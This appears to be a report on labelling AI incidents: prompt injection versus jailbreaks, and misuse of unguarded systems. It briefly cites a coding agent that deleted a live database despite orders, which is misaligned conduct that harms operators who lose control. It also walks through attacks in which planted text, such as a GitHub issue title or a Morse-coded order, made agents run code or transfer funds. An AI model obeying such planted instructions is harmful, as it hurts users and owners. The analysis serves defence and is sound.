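Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak to steal anything. Microsoft said bad actors hadn't accessed user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none", in an assessment made three days after the advisory. Microsoft has an interest in reporting that its customers were safe, but it is also best placed to check.

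EchoLeak belongs with the demonstrations, as a hazard in the OECD's terms or an issue in the AI Incident Database's, but its coverage could easily lead a coder to record it as a theft. Reddy and Gujral's title calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is true in the sense that the method worked on a product companies were using. SecurityWeek's headline, *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, could suggest that someone stole data, while the article describes an attack that criminals "could have" used.

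The OECD's monitor classed a similar report as an incident. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (OECD, 2026) covers weaknesses in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, two products for building AI agents. The stated reason for the classification is that the weaknesses "were exploited in practice (not just theoretical)" and that data leaked. But a researcher who extracts test data from a working product has also exploited a weakness in practice. The classification should depend on whose data it was and who took it.

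### Amazon Q, an attack that failed

In July 2025 an intruder altered the extension that adds Amazon's AI coding assistant, Amazon Q, to the code editor VS Code. The intruder added a prompt with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

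AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the break-in to an access token with overly broad permissions, so it didn't involve fooling a language model. The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. A syntax error stopped the code from running, and Amazon reported that the code changed nothing in any customer's systems.

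Unlike EchoLeak, this was a real attack, but the assistant never acted on the instruction, so the event does not meet the third condition. The AI Incident Database could reasonably treat it as near harm, because the attacker's own mistake, rather than a safeguard, prevented the damage.

"Tampered software" describes the Amazon Q incident better than "prompt injection", the label the press used, although a prompt was the part meant to do the damage. The code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line tool when the extension started, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*. Had the code run, the assistant would have received the order to delete files as a request, not as part of a document it was reading. A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved content might still have obeyed it.

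A software package can also carry a true prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives as content. For example, an attacker can put it in a comment or help file, where a programmer's assistant reads and obeys it. Amazon Q also had this kind of weakness. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that the assistant could run commands without asking for confirmation when a user had it open a malicious file.

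### Cline, an attack that reached users

The best-documented case of 2026 began with an AI agent that sorted bug reports for Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. Cline's developers work in public on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". In December 2025 they set up the agent, which was based on Claude, to read and answer new issues, and gave it permission to run commands.

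Adnan Khan, a security researcher, realised that an instruction in an issue's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The attacker could then tamper with stored files that Cline's release process reused, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Khan confirmed the first step on a copy of the project. Khan reported the problem on 1 January and wrote again three times, but Cline acted only after Khan published the findings on 9 February.

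Cline removed the agent that day and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline's editor extensions weren't affected, according to The Hacker News (2026).

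The harm was fairly mild. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) describes OpenClaw as non-malicious and the rest of the package as identical to the previous release. Cline found no evidence that the attacker had exposed users' data. Still, thousands of downloads came with an unrequested agent that could have broad access to the computer, and the attacker could have used the same token to publish something much more harmful.

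AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) attributes the theft of the credentials to prompt injection, with the usual caveat that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited it. The evidence is good but indirect. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's release process from 31 January to 3 February, before the findings were public, and thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in, but was not sure. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) later traced the break-in to an issue whose title contained an injected instruction.

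If that account is correct, all three conditions hold. An outsider wrote the title, Cline's developers wanted the agent to sort the issue, not obey it, and the agent obeyed. The people who downloaded the altered version were not users of that agent and probably didn't know it existed. Cline had removed the agent eight days before they were affected.

The attack also depended on an ordinary mistake, since revoking the right token would have prevented the unauthorised release. The prompt injection label still fits. The attacker apparently got the token through the agent, so the incident meets the AI Incident Database's test for whether AI played a part. A codebook that allows several labels per incident could also record the stolen credentials.

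### Grok and Bankrbot, an instruction passed between agents

One AI system can pass a planted instruction to another. In one of Greshake and colleagues' trial applications, an email assistant read a message containing such an instruction, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the instruction to them. A contact's assistant would then receive it from a familiar address. Anyone coding the incident has to trace the instruction past the last sender to the attacker who wrote it.

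Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on the social network X, and the trading bot Bankrbot could move cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok's account. In May 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), an X user asked Grok to translate a message from Morse code and relay it to Bankrbot. The message was an order to transfer 3 billion tokens, worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000, and Bankrbot carried it out. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankrbot's operator later got about 80% of the money back.

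The right label depends on which of the two systems a coder examines. The attacker was Grok's user and openly asked it for a translation, so no third party was involved at that stage. Bankrbot, however, received the order from the account that controlled the wallet. The attacker had written the order and had no right to the money, which makes this a clear case of a confused deputy. Since Bankrbot made the transfer, prompt injection is the better label.

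OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) also uses that label, and counts the stolen tokens as harm to property. But its explanation attributes the theft to how the AI "interpreted user input", which describes the attacker's exchange with Grok. A coder looking only at that exchange might call it a jailbreak, and would then need evidence that the Morse code got the order past a safeguard.

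## Whether jailbreaks and prompt injection are one category or two

Choosing between "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as a label for the Bankrbot theft only makes sense if the two are different things. Some security specialists separate them, while others treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Cisco separated them for nine months and then put both in a single category.

Part of the disagreement concerns a kind of attack that neither the chatbot case nor the inbox case covers. Suppose the letting agency also has a chatbot on its website, which the developer has instructed to discuss only the tenant's own account. A tenant types an instruction that overrides the developer's, and the chatbot gives him a former neighbour's new address. In this website case, the tenant is the system's user, as in a jailbreak, but he has hijacked the agency's product and taken its data.

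### Willison's argument for two terms

Willison (2024), who had coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definitions of both terms. Prompt injection attacks target applications built on language models, and work by joining "untrusted user input with a trusted prompt constructed by the application's developer". Jailbreaks "attempt to subvert safety filters built into the LLMs themselves".

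The two attacks therefore have different targets, which affects what an attacker can gain. Jailbreaking a model gets the attacker an answer that its developer wanted to withhold, while hijacking an application may give them access to anything the application can reach, such as customer records or an email account.

Willison's test for prompt injection is whether trusted and untrusted text are joined, regardless of who wrote the untrusted text. The website case meets this test even though no third party planted anything, so Willison's definition is wider than the one that covers only planted instructions.

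In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) describes having long regarded jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. Then Riley Goodside posted an attack that used invisible text, and another poster questioned whether it was prompt injection. According to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Willison's explanation in that discussion helped persuade Schulhoff that jailbreaking and prompt injection are distinct problems.

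The joining test has a weakness because commercial chatbots also join a developer's standing instructions to whatever the user types. When the thief jailbreaks the chatbot, his text meets Willison's condition for prompt injection and also gets past the model's refusal training, so both definitions seem to apply. A defender of the distinction can answer that the thief defeated the training and left the developer's instructions alone. But a coder would then have to find out which protection failed, and can't tell that from the fact that the text was joined.

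### OWASP's nested definition

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes widely used lists of software risks. In its 2025 list for language model applications, OWASP states that "Jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection" in which the attacker's inputs cause the model to "disregard its safety protocols" (quoted in FireTail's *Prompt Injection*, 2025).

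OWASP defines prompt injection broadly enough to include jailbreaks. In the 2026 edition, the term covers any input from a legitimate user or an attacker that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* also lists retrieved documents, tool outputs, images and stored memories as possible inputs. Every successful jailbreak fits this definition, because no developer intends its safeguards to fail. Input from a customer who accidentally confuses a chatbot seems to fit too, even though there is no attacker. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, lists direct and indirect jailbreaks under prompt injection in the 2026 edition, so OWASP probably still treats jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection.

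The scheme is consistent, but a tracker that recorded only "prompt injection" would not distinguish the chatbot case from the inbox case. OWASP regards that difference as important for defence. Its 2025 entry, translated in full in coky-t's *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, advises developers to reduce prompt injection through system prompts and input handling, and says that preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

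Even this broad category contains few recorded incidents. OWASP (2026) says its new edition is based on thousands of real incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. It stayed first because a vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking.

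OWASP explains the low count by saying that security teams fight prompt injection so hard that few clean examples reach public databases. That may be right, but the low count is not evidence for it. Attackers may use the method less than practitioners fear. Coders may also have classified some injections by their consequences, since OWASP's list has a separate category for disclosing sensitive information.

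### How NIST divides the attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also once placed one category inside the other. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a January 2024 note on NIST's report of the same name, Willison objected that the agency had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection.

The next edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks mainly by who carries them out. In a "direct prompting attack", the attacker is the system's primary user. One kind is the jailbreak, which is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Another is direct prompt injection, in which the user's instructions are added to more trusted ones, such as the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model reads, and the attack often harms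 the primary user.

Under NIST's definitions, a jailbreak is thus a kind of direct prompting attack and no longer a kind of prompt injection. One attack can still be both, as in the chatbot case, where the thief is trying to get round a restriction and the chatbot's software adds his text to its developer's instructions. NIST does not always follow its own definitions. Its report's index calls the whole group of direct prompting attacks "Prompt Injection", and one passage describes an attacker who could "inject" a jailbreak.

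The table applies each scheme to the three cases. It includes both versions of Cisco's framework, in which "goal hijacking" means diverting a system from its intended task.

| Scheme | Chatbot case | Website case | Inbox case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| OWASP | Prompt injection, in the form of a jailbreak | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
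| NIST, by Vassilev and colleagues | Direct prompting attack (jailbreak) | Direct prompting attack (direct prompt injection) | Indirect prompt injection |
| Cisco, December 2025 | Jailbreak, or goal hijacking | Goal hijacking | Goal hijacking |
| Cisco, 2026 | Goal hijacking | Goal hijacking | Goal hijacking |

Willison and NIST both separate the chatbot case from the inbox case, but they classify the website case differently. Willison groups it with the inbox case because both are attacks on an application, while NIST groups it with the chatbot case because the user is the attacker in both. Two coders who agree on all the facts of the website case, and agree that jailbreaks and prompt injections are different, could therefore still label it differently.

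### Cisco's change of mind

The first version of Cisco's framework, published in December 2025 as *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), sorted threats into 19 objectives, which are the attacker's goals, then into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The first objective, goal hijacking, included techniques such as direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and instructions hidden in images, audio or video. The second, jailbreak, had a single technique of the same name and five subtechniques.

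The two objectives overlapped from the start. Chang and colleagues defined direct prompt injection to include input meant to "bypass safety constraints", which is also the purpose of a jailbreak. They listed obfuscation, or disguising the text, as a subtechnique of direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreak. They also gave examples in which either a jailbreak or a direct prompt injection could make a system produce forbidden material. Two analysts could therefore apply these definitions correctly and file the same attack under different objectives.

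Nine months later Cisco merged the two. It explained in *Evolving With Agentic Risk* that the distinction had been "difficult to apply" in practice. Goal hijacking now covers both kinds of attack. Readers can still separate the cases using the techniques listed under it, which record differences such as where the input came from and which defences are appropriate.

Cisco reused old identifiers in the new version, so older records can be misread. It gave jailbreak's number, OB-002, to a new objective called Agentic Autonomy Failures, which covers agents that go wrong without any outside instruction. One of Cisco's examples is a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated orders to change nothing. The code AITech-2.1, which used to mean jailbreak, now means that an agent exceeded its authority. If a tracker had tagged a jailbreak with that code in January 2026, a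 reader using the new version would wrongly conclude that there was no attacker.

OWASP's lists have the same problem. Respan points out that LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but means unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources) in the 2026 edition. A tracker that uses these codes needs to store the version with each one.

### The case for merging

Cisco's reasoning has four steps:

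1. Attackers can use many of the same techniques for prompt injection and for jailbreaks.
2. Researchers therefore disagree about how to label the hardest cases.
3. A detector that has to separate two heavily overlapping categories gets poorer labels and becomes less reliable.
4. One category should therefore cover both.

The Bing Chat tests support the first step well, since they used the same kind of text both as a typed jailbreak and as a planted instruction. But they also give a reason to record where the text came from, because the chatbot's defences covered only one of the two routes.

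There is less evidence for the second step. Cisco predicts that if five researchers classified the hardest attacks, "the answers will likely differ", but it gives no measurements of how often they do. The prediction also covers only the hardest attacks, and people can disagree about those while agreeing about nearly all the others.

The case for merging the two categories depends on the proportion of attacks that are hard to classify, which Cisco doesn't report. Suppose two coders agree on 95% of ordinary attacks and only half of the hard ones. If 10 of 100 attacks are hard, the coders agree on about 90, and merging the categories would discard a distinction they usually draw in the same way. If 60 are hard, they agree on only 68, and the case for merging is much stronger.

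Some of the disagreement may also come from the definitions. The website case is hard only because Willison and NIST divide the attacks differently, so a codebook can settle it by choosing one of the two rules. Cisco already resolves hard cases by writing a detailed specification for each category, which it calls a constitution, with examples of cases that fall inside and outside it. Cisco argues that people can't keep so much detail in mind, but that a language model can apply the whole specification to every decision. A constitution might also have preserved the old distinction, and Cisco doesn't explain why it merged the categories instead.

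The third step is convincing for detectors, which are programs that examine text and flag attacks. Developers often train them on labelled examples. If some examples are labelled "jailbreak" and others that look almost the same are labelled "prompt injection", the detector can't learn a consistent difference between them. Merging the labels removes this problem. It also does little harm if the service blocks both kinds of attack anyway, because the error that matters most is missing an attack.

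A tracker's coders, by contrast, work after the event, when there is nothing left to block. They can look beyond the wording to ask who wrote the text and how it reached the system. They can also enter "unknown", which is no use to a detector that has to allow or block a message. Their records are useful mainly for working out what to fix. The fourth step therefore follows for a detector but not for a tracker.

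In describing its new objective, Cisco separates an agent that "drifted on its own" from one that something pushed, because the difference matters for attribution and each problem needs its own controls. The same reasons support separating cases where a user pushes a system from cases where an outsider does.

Trackers do have one good use for a merged category. A coder may be able to tell from a news story that somebody manipulated a chatbot with carefully chosen text, but not who wrote the text. The coder could then record a broad label such as goal hijacking and leave the narrower one blank instead of guessing.

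### The case for keeping them apart

People who favour separate labels point to differences in who is harmed, what would fix the problem and who is responsible. These differences are real, but each is less clear-cut than it first appears.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are better distinguished by whether the user wanted the harmful result than by who was harmed. A prompt injection often harms the user and a jailbreak usually harms somebody else, but in both the chatbot case and the inbox case, the person who loses €1,200 is the tenant, who uses neither system.

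The remedies differ more, though they also overlap. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* describes prompt injection as a weakness in how an application handles outside data, and jailbreaking as a weakness in the model's safety training. It attributes several breaches in 2025 to organisations defending against both in the same way. Promptfoo sells security tools and has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but OWASP gives similar advice despite holding the opposite view of the categories.

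Only some of the defences NIST lists against direct attacks would also help against planted instructions. These include marking off untrusted text, screening the model's output, and designing the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes misbehave. Others work only if the user is the attacker. For example, a company can monitor accounts and ban people who appear malicious. That might stop the thief in the chatbot case, but in the inbox case it would lock out the letting agency and leave the thief free to email someone else.

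The two cases also differ in who is responsible. In the chatbot case, investigators would look at the thief and the company that trained the model, while in the inbox case they would also ask who connected the assistant to incoming mail and let it send messages without approval. One company may have both trained the model and set up the assistant, in which case the label is mainly useful for deciding which of its teams should act.

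Even so, one incident can fit both labels. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls jailbreaking and prompt injection "two distinct techniques" but explains that a prompt injection can jailbreak a model, and that jailbreaking methods can help an injection succeed. When planted text also gets past a model's refusals, a tracker can record both weaknesses only if it keeps the labels separate and allows both on the same incident.

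Trackers still need a rule for the website case. NIST's grouping is more useful to them than Willison's, because the man is responsible for what he typed and the agency can act against his account. If the developer's instruction to discuss only his own account counts as a safeguard, he jailbroke the chatbot. A coder who files the case under prompt injection should at least record that the injected instruction came from the user.

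### Mixed terms in public records

In April 2025 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software weaknesses, published a notice about two chatbot jailbreaks. The first worked on eight companies' services and the second on seven. Both relied on how a user framed the conversation, not on planted content. Yet the notice describes the second as a way the services can be "jailbroken through prompt injection".

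Under OWASP's definition, this phrase is correct but redundant, because every jailbreak is a prompt injection. If prompt injection means planted instructions, the phrase is wrong. Under Willison's definition, it is debatable, because these chatbots join the user's text to a developer's instructions. A coder who copied both terms into a database would record a third-party attack that never happened.

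DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company named in the notice, had a reason to care about the label. The person who reported the problem had apparently got the company's chatbot to reveal its system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these details up and that nothing had leaked. It therefore considered the event "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability".

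The first description implies a need for better safety training, while the second would suggest that the product needs redesigning, so DeepSeek had an incentive to prefer the first. The label still fits the facts in the notice, since a user typed the text to get past restrictions. It doesn't settle whether anything leaked, which only DeepSeek could check by comparing the chatbot's answer with the real system prompt.

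The OECD's monitor contains a plainer mistake, at least for anyone who reserves "prompt injection" for planted instructions. *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* describes how users tricked a chatbot on the messaging platform Discord into giving instructions for making dangerous substances and malicious software. The summary, which a language model wrote, presents this as an example of "the risks of prompt injection attacks". But it also describes the trick as a way to bypass safety filters, and the explanation below it attributes the manipulation to users.

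Those details describe a jailbreak. Someone who searched the monitor for cases where outsiders hijacked other people's assistants would wrongly count Clyde, and someone who searched for jailbreaks by name could miss it. The mistake is easy to correct because the entry includes who manipulated the chatbot and what they got past. If the entry had only the label, a later coder would have to go back to the news reports.

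## Misuse of systems that had no safeguard in the way

In the laptop case, the thief asks a model for a fraudulent email and has no safeguard to get round. To call an event unguarded misuse, a coder needs evidence of three things:

1. A person used an AI system for a purpose they knew to be harmful.
2. The system gave them the help they wanted.
3. The system had no working safeguard against that use.

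The first condition rules out accidents. Someone who asks an image generator for a beach scene and gets a nude picture of a recognisable neighbour hasn't misused the generator. The third condition applies to a particular use, not the whole system. A generator that blocks requests to draw weapons but makes nude images of anyone in a photograph has no safeguard against the second use.

Some events are neither jailbreaks nor misuse of an unguarded system. For example, a filter may miss a thief's plain request even though it usually catches such requests. A coder can record the event as deliberate misuse and note that the safeguard failed without an attack.

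### Why the safeguard was missing

Systems lack safeguards for different reasons, and the reason usually shows who could have prevented the harm.

| Kind of case | Who could have prevented it | Is "unguarded" exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool built for harm | Lawmakers, and companies that host or distribute the tool | Yes, but "harm by design" says more |
| Open-weight model released without refusals | The developer, before release | Yes |
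| Model whose safeguards someone removed | Whoever removed them, or hosts the altered copy | Only at the time of use |
| Product that permits the use | The company that runs it | Yes, for that use |
| Request that looks ordinary | Often only someone who sees what happens next | No |

The thief's laptop runs an open-weight model released without refusals. Its developer could have trained it to refuse fraud before releasing it, but can't now add a filter to the thief's copy or close his account. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, takes this limit into account in its rules on AI-generated sexual images. If people get around a system's safeguards, the provider must respond, but only with measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. The regulation gives open-source release as an example.

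Anyone who has a model's files can undo its refusal training by training it further, then publish the altered copy. This is not a jailbreak, because a jailbreak is an input and retraining changes the system itself. People who download the altered copy have no refusals to get around. If someone retrains a model and then uses it for fraud, unguarded misuse is still the right label, but the entry should say that they removed the refusals. Otherwise a reader might blame a developer who had trained the model carefully.

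The European Union sets a similar limit, requiring providers to account for foreseeable ways of bypassing their safeguards "without significant technical modification". Retraining a model would probably count as such a modification, while rewording a request would not.

Some companies' products permit harmful use. In 2023, users of the online forum 4chan used a product from ElevenLabs to imitate celebrities' voices in hateful and violent recordings. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) counts this as misuse. If the product let customers imitate anyone's voice without permission, the company permitted this use in practice, whatever its terms of service said. It could have prevented the harm by checking whose voice a customer was copying.

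The label "unguarded" is least accurate when the request looks ordinary. Suppose a thief asks a well-defended chatbot for a polite letter telling tenants that their letting agency has changed banks, with a blank for the account number. Real agencies send such letters, and nothing in the request shows that it comes from a thief, so the chatbot's safeguards may work well and still have nothing to detect. Hoffmann describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use, since a guardrail that stopped a model from writing phishing emails would probably stop it from writing other emails too. The tenant's bank has a better chance than the chatbot of stopping the fraud if it compares the name on the account with the agency's.

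Older kinds of AI have the same weakness. People who wanted to silence TikTok creators from minority groups mass-reported their posts until the platform's moderation algorithm removed the posts. They used the report button that TikTok provides. TikTok could have detected the abuse only from the pattern of reports across many accounts.

A case involving Google's image search comes closer to prompt injection. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller". No such product exists, so anyone who searched for the phrase saw the ovens first. As in a prompt injection, outsiders planted content that a system later processed for an innocent user. But they planted a false description, not an instruction, and the search engine matched words to pictures as usual, so Hoffmann reasonably calls this misuse.

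### CSET's six mechanisms

These examples come from a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's researchers had already annotated more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. For each one they traced the events that led from the use of an AI system to the harm, which they call the chain of harm. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional, from patterns that recurred in these chains.

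| Mechanism | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| AI misuse | Someone uses a system to do harm, against its developer's intentions | The imitations of celebrities' voices |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Users evading ChatGPT's guardrails soon after its release |
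| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased | An Arkansas program that miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failures of human oversight | People supervising the system don't catch or overrule its mistakes | Reviewers who upheld more than half of a voice-recognition program's accusations of cheating, though it had flagged 97% of test recordings |
| Integration harm | A working system does unintended harm because of where someone uses it | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff unpredictable hours |

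The incidents behind this list were not randomly selected, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. So Hoffmann tested the six mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents, allowing more than one mechanism for each. AI failures were the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 incidents.

Hoffmann couldn't tell whether 48 of the 200 incident records described harm by design or misuse, and counted them separately. Outsiders usually can't see which model a product runs on. For example, the owners of a website that sells fake nude pictures may have built a model for the purpose, or they may be using another company's model against that company's wishes.

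The 48 incidents make up 24% of the sample. If sampling error were the only source of error, the share in the whole database would probably be between 18% and 30%. The share among all AI incidents could be quite different, because the database depends on news reports and so overrepresents events that attract attention. The labels are also Hoffmann's own, and the study doesn't report how often a second coder would have agreed with them.

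Hoffmann keeps the distinction because different people intend the harm, and stopping them takes different measures. A ban on making certain tools is aimed at developers who want to cause harm. It does little about customers who misuse a general-purpose model, whose developer might instead control its outputs or restrict who can use it. This is a good reason to separate the two when the evidence allows. For the other 48 incidents, the distinction doesn't help anyone decide what to fix, though their number shows how much trackers would gain from knowing which model was involved.

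#### Why "misuse" doesn't mean "unguarded"

CSET's categories of "misuse" and "attacks" overlap too much to separate unguarded misuse from jailbreaks and prompt injections. Hoffmann acknowledges that several mechanisms can operate at once, and that people often attack AI systems in order to misuse them. For example, a thief who jailbreaks a chatbot and uses its answer to steal rent has both attacked and misused it.

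Hoffmann classes jailbreaking as an attack and describes it as relying on prompt injection, in the broad sense of that term. But people who use language models to write malware appear under both attacks and misuse. Hoffmann's examples of misuse include criminals who created malware with ChatGPT, and the examples of attacks include hackers who tried dozens of prompting strategies to get malware from several models. The criminals who used ChatGPT may also have needed a jailbreak. If a coder records misuse and no attack, the system may have had no safeguard, or the coder may not know how the user got the answer.

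The 48 undecided incidents could include jailbreaks for the same reason. A tool built for harm has no safeguard for its users to defeat, but someone who misused an ordinary model may have had to get past its refusals. A coder who can't tell which kind of tool was used can't assume that it was unguarded.

Harm by design covers events that involve no misuse. Hoffmann includes autonomous weapons, which armies may use lawfully, and online marketplaces accused of rigging their search results to favour their own products. In the marketplace cases, the developer causes the harm, and shoppers who use the system are among those affected. A codebook therefore needs a separate label for harm by design, which can appear alongside unguarded misuse when a customer uses a harmful tool on someone else.

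### "Nudify" services

The most common example of that combination is an app or website that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Hoffmann finds dozens of incidents involving such images in the AI Incident Database, and the victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. Image generators have existed since about 2017, but incidents surged as these "nudify" services became easier to find online.

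A customer of such a service uploads a picture and gets what the service advertises. The service is unguarded, but "misuse" is an odd word for this, because the customer is using the product exactly as its developer intended. It is misuse only in the sense that it wrongs the person in the photograph. Telling the developer that a safeguard is missing would achieve nothing, because a working safeguard would put the service out of business.

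Lawmakers have therefore turned to prohibition. The EU now bans the supply of AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudify websites. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but this result is what one would expect from developers who already ignore the harm they cause.

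Other companies can make these apps harder to find. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that when the ban began, the European Commission demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they stop such apps from spreading on their platforms. An incident record that names only the app's developer would leave out the companies that distributed it. A field for the distributor would help a regulator more than details about the prompt.

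The EU's rules allow a service to make intimate images if the person shown has agreed, which makes some cases hard to classify. The service has to collect that consent reliably and be able to demonstrate it. Suppose a website instead asks customers to tick a box saying that they have permission, and a customer ticks it falsely. This is better described as unguarded misuse than as a jailbreak, even though he lied to get past a supposed safeguard, because anyone can tick the box and nobody checks it. Unguarded misuse would no longer be the better label if the website verified consent with the person in the picture and the customer forged her reply.

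The coder can record harm by design if a news story about a school names the nudify app that a pupil used, but should leave the mechanism blank if the story says only that he used "AI".

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used Grok to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users needed only a picture and a few words. The article cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

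Grok's owner did not sell fake nudes as a business, and X had some protections, but they were weak or came too late. According to a Washington Post report that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. By one estimate, the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. A lawsuit alleges that xAI failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". Vergnolle goes further and argues that guardrails were "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Vergnolle's article is an opinion piece and the lawsuit contains only one side's claims, but users got the images easily, which supports the general claim that the guardrails were inadequate.

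X had also told regulators that it had the risk under control. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X has published three annual reports under this law, and none of them assesses Grok. In one, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates the risk of its spread on the platform as low. Vergnolle finds that the reports focus on protecting children mainly by checking users' ages and limiting what minors can access. These measures don't protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

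X publicly placed the responsibility on its users. In early January its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Punishing users afterwards is a safeguard of sorts, because closing an account may stop its owner from making another image. But it doesn't prevent the first image, and the user doesn't have to get around it to make that image.

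Regulators have instead examined the company. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation into X that month, citing "deeply concerning reports" that people were using Grok to create and share undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October. The European Commission is also investigating X. Vergnolle regards that investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce the Digital Services Act even when the content is plainly illegal.

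Descriptions of the case differ in whether they present the users or Grok as responsible. Ofcom's statement describes people using the chatbot, while The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes Grok as generating the images. A coder who relied on this wording might record misuse from one report and an AI failure from the other, even though the facts in both are that users asked for the images and Grok made them.

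#### Choosing a label

Most of these images are best classed as unguarded misuse, because the users wanted a harmful result and Grok produced it in response to a plain request. Among the five kinds of case, they belong with products that permitted the use. X's warning shows that it officially prohibited illegal content, but a written rule alone does not count as a safeguard.

One label can't be accurate for all of the images, though. Grok may have refused some requests, and some users may have reworded theirs until it complied, which would be jailbreaking. Trackers generally group thousands of such images into one incident, so the coder has to describe the usual case and, if the codebook allows it, add a second label for the exceptions. Counting the exceptions would require X's logs.

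Vergnolle's claim that the guardrails were missing on purpose might suggest harm by design. The article cites xAI's launch of a "spicy mode" for making videos as evidence of the company's attitude. But wanting to offer racier content is different from wanting to produce images of abuse. Hoffmann notes that intention is a matter of degree, and that many incidents result from negligence or reckless disregard of foreseeable harm. In borderline cases between harm by design and integration harm, Hoffmann assumes that the developer meant no harm unless there is evidence that it did. If a coder applies this rule to Grok, xAI's conduct looks reckless and the users' conduct looks like misuse.

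The EU's new ban addresses this situation, but it took effect about a year after the first images appeared, so it didn't apply to them at the time. According to Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, the ban covers systems intended to make such images, and a provider can also break the law if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks adequate safeguards.

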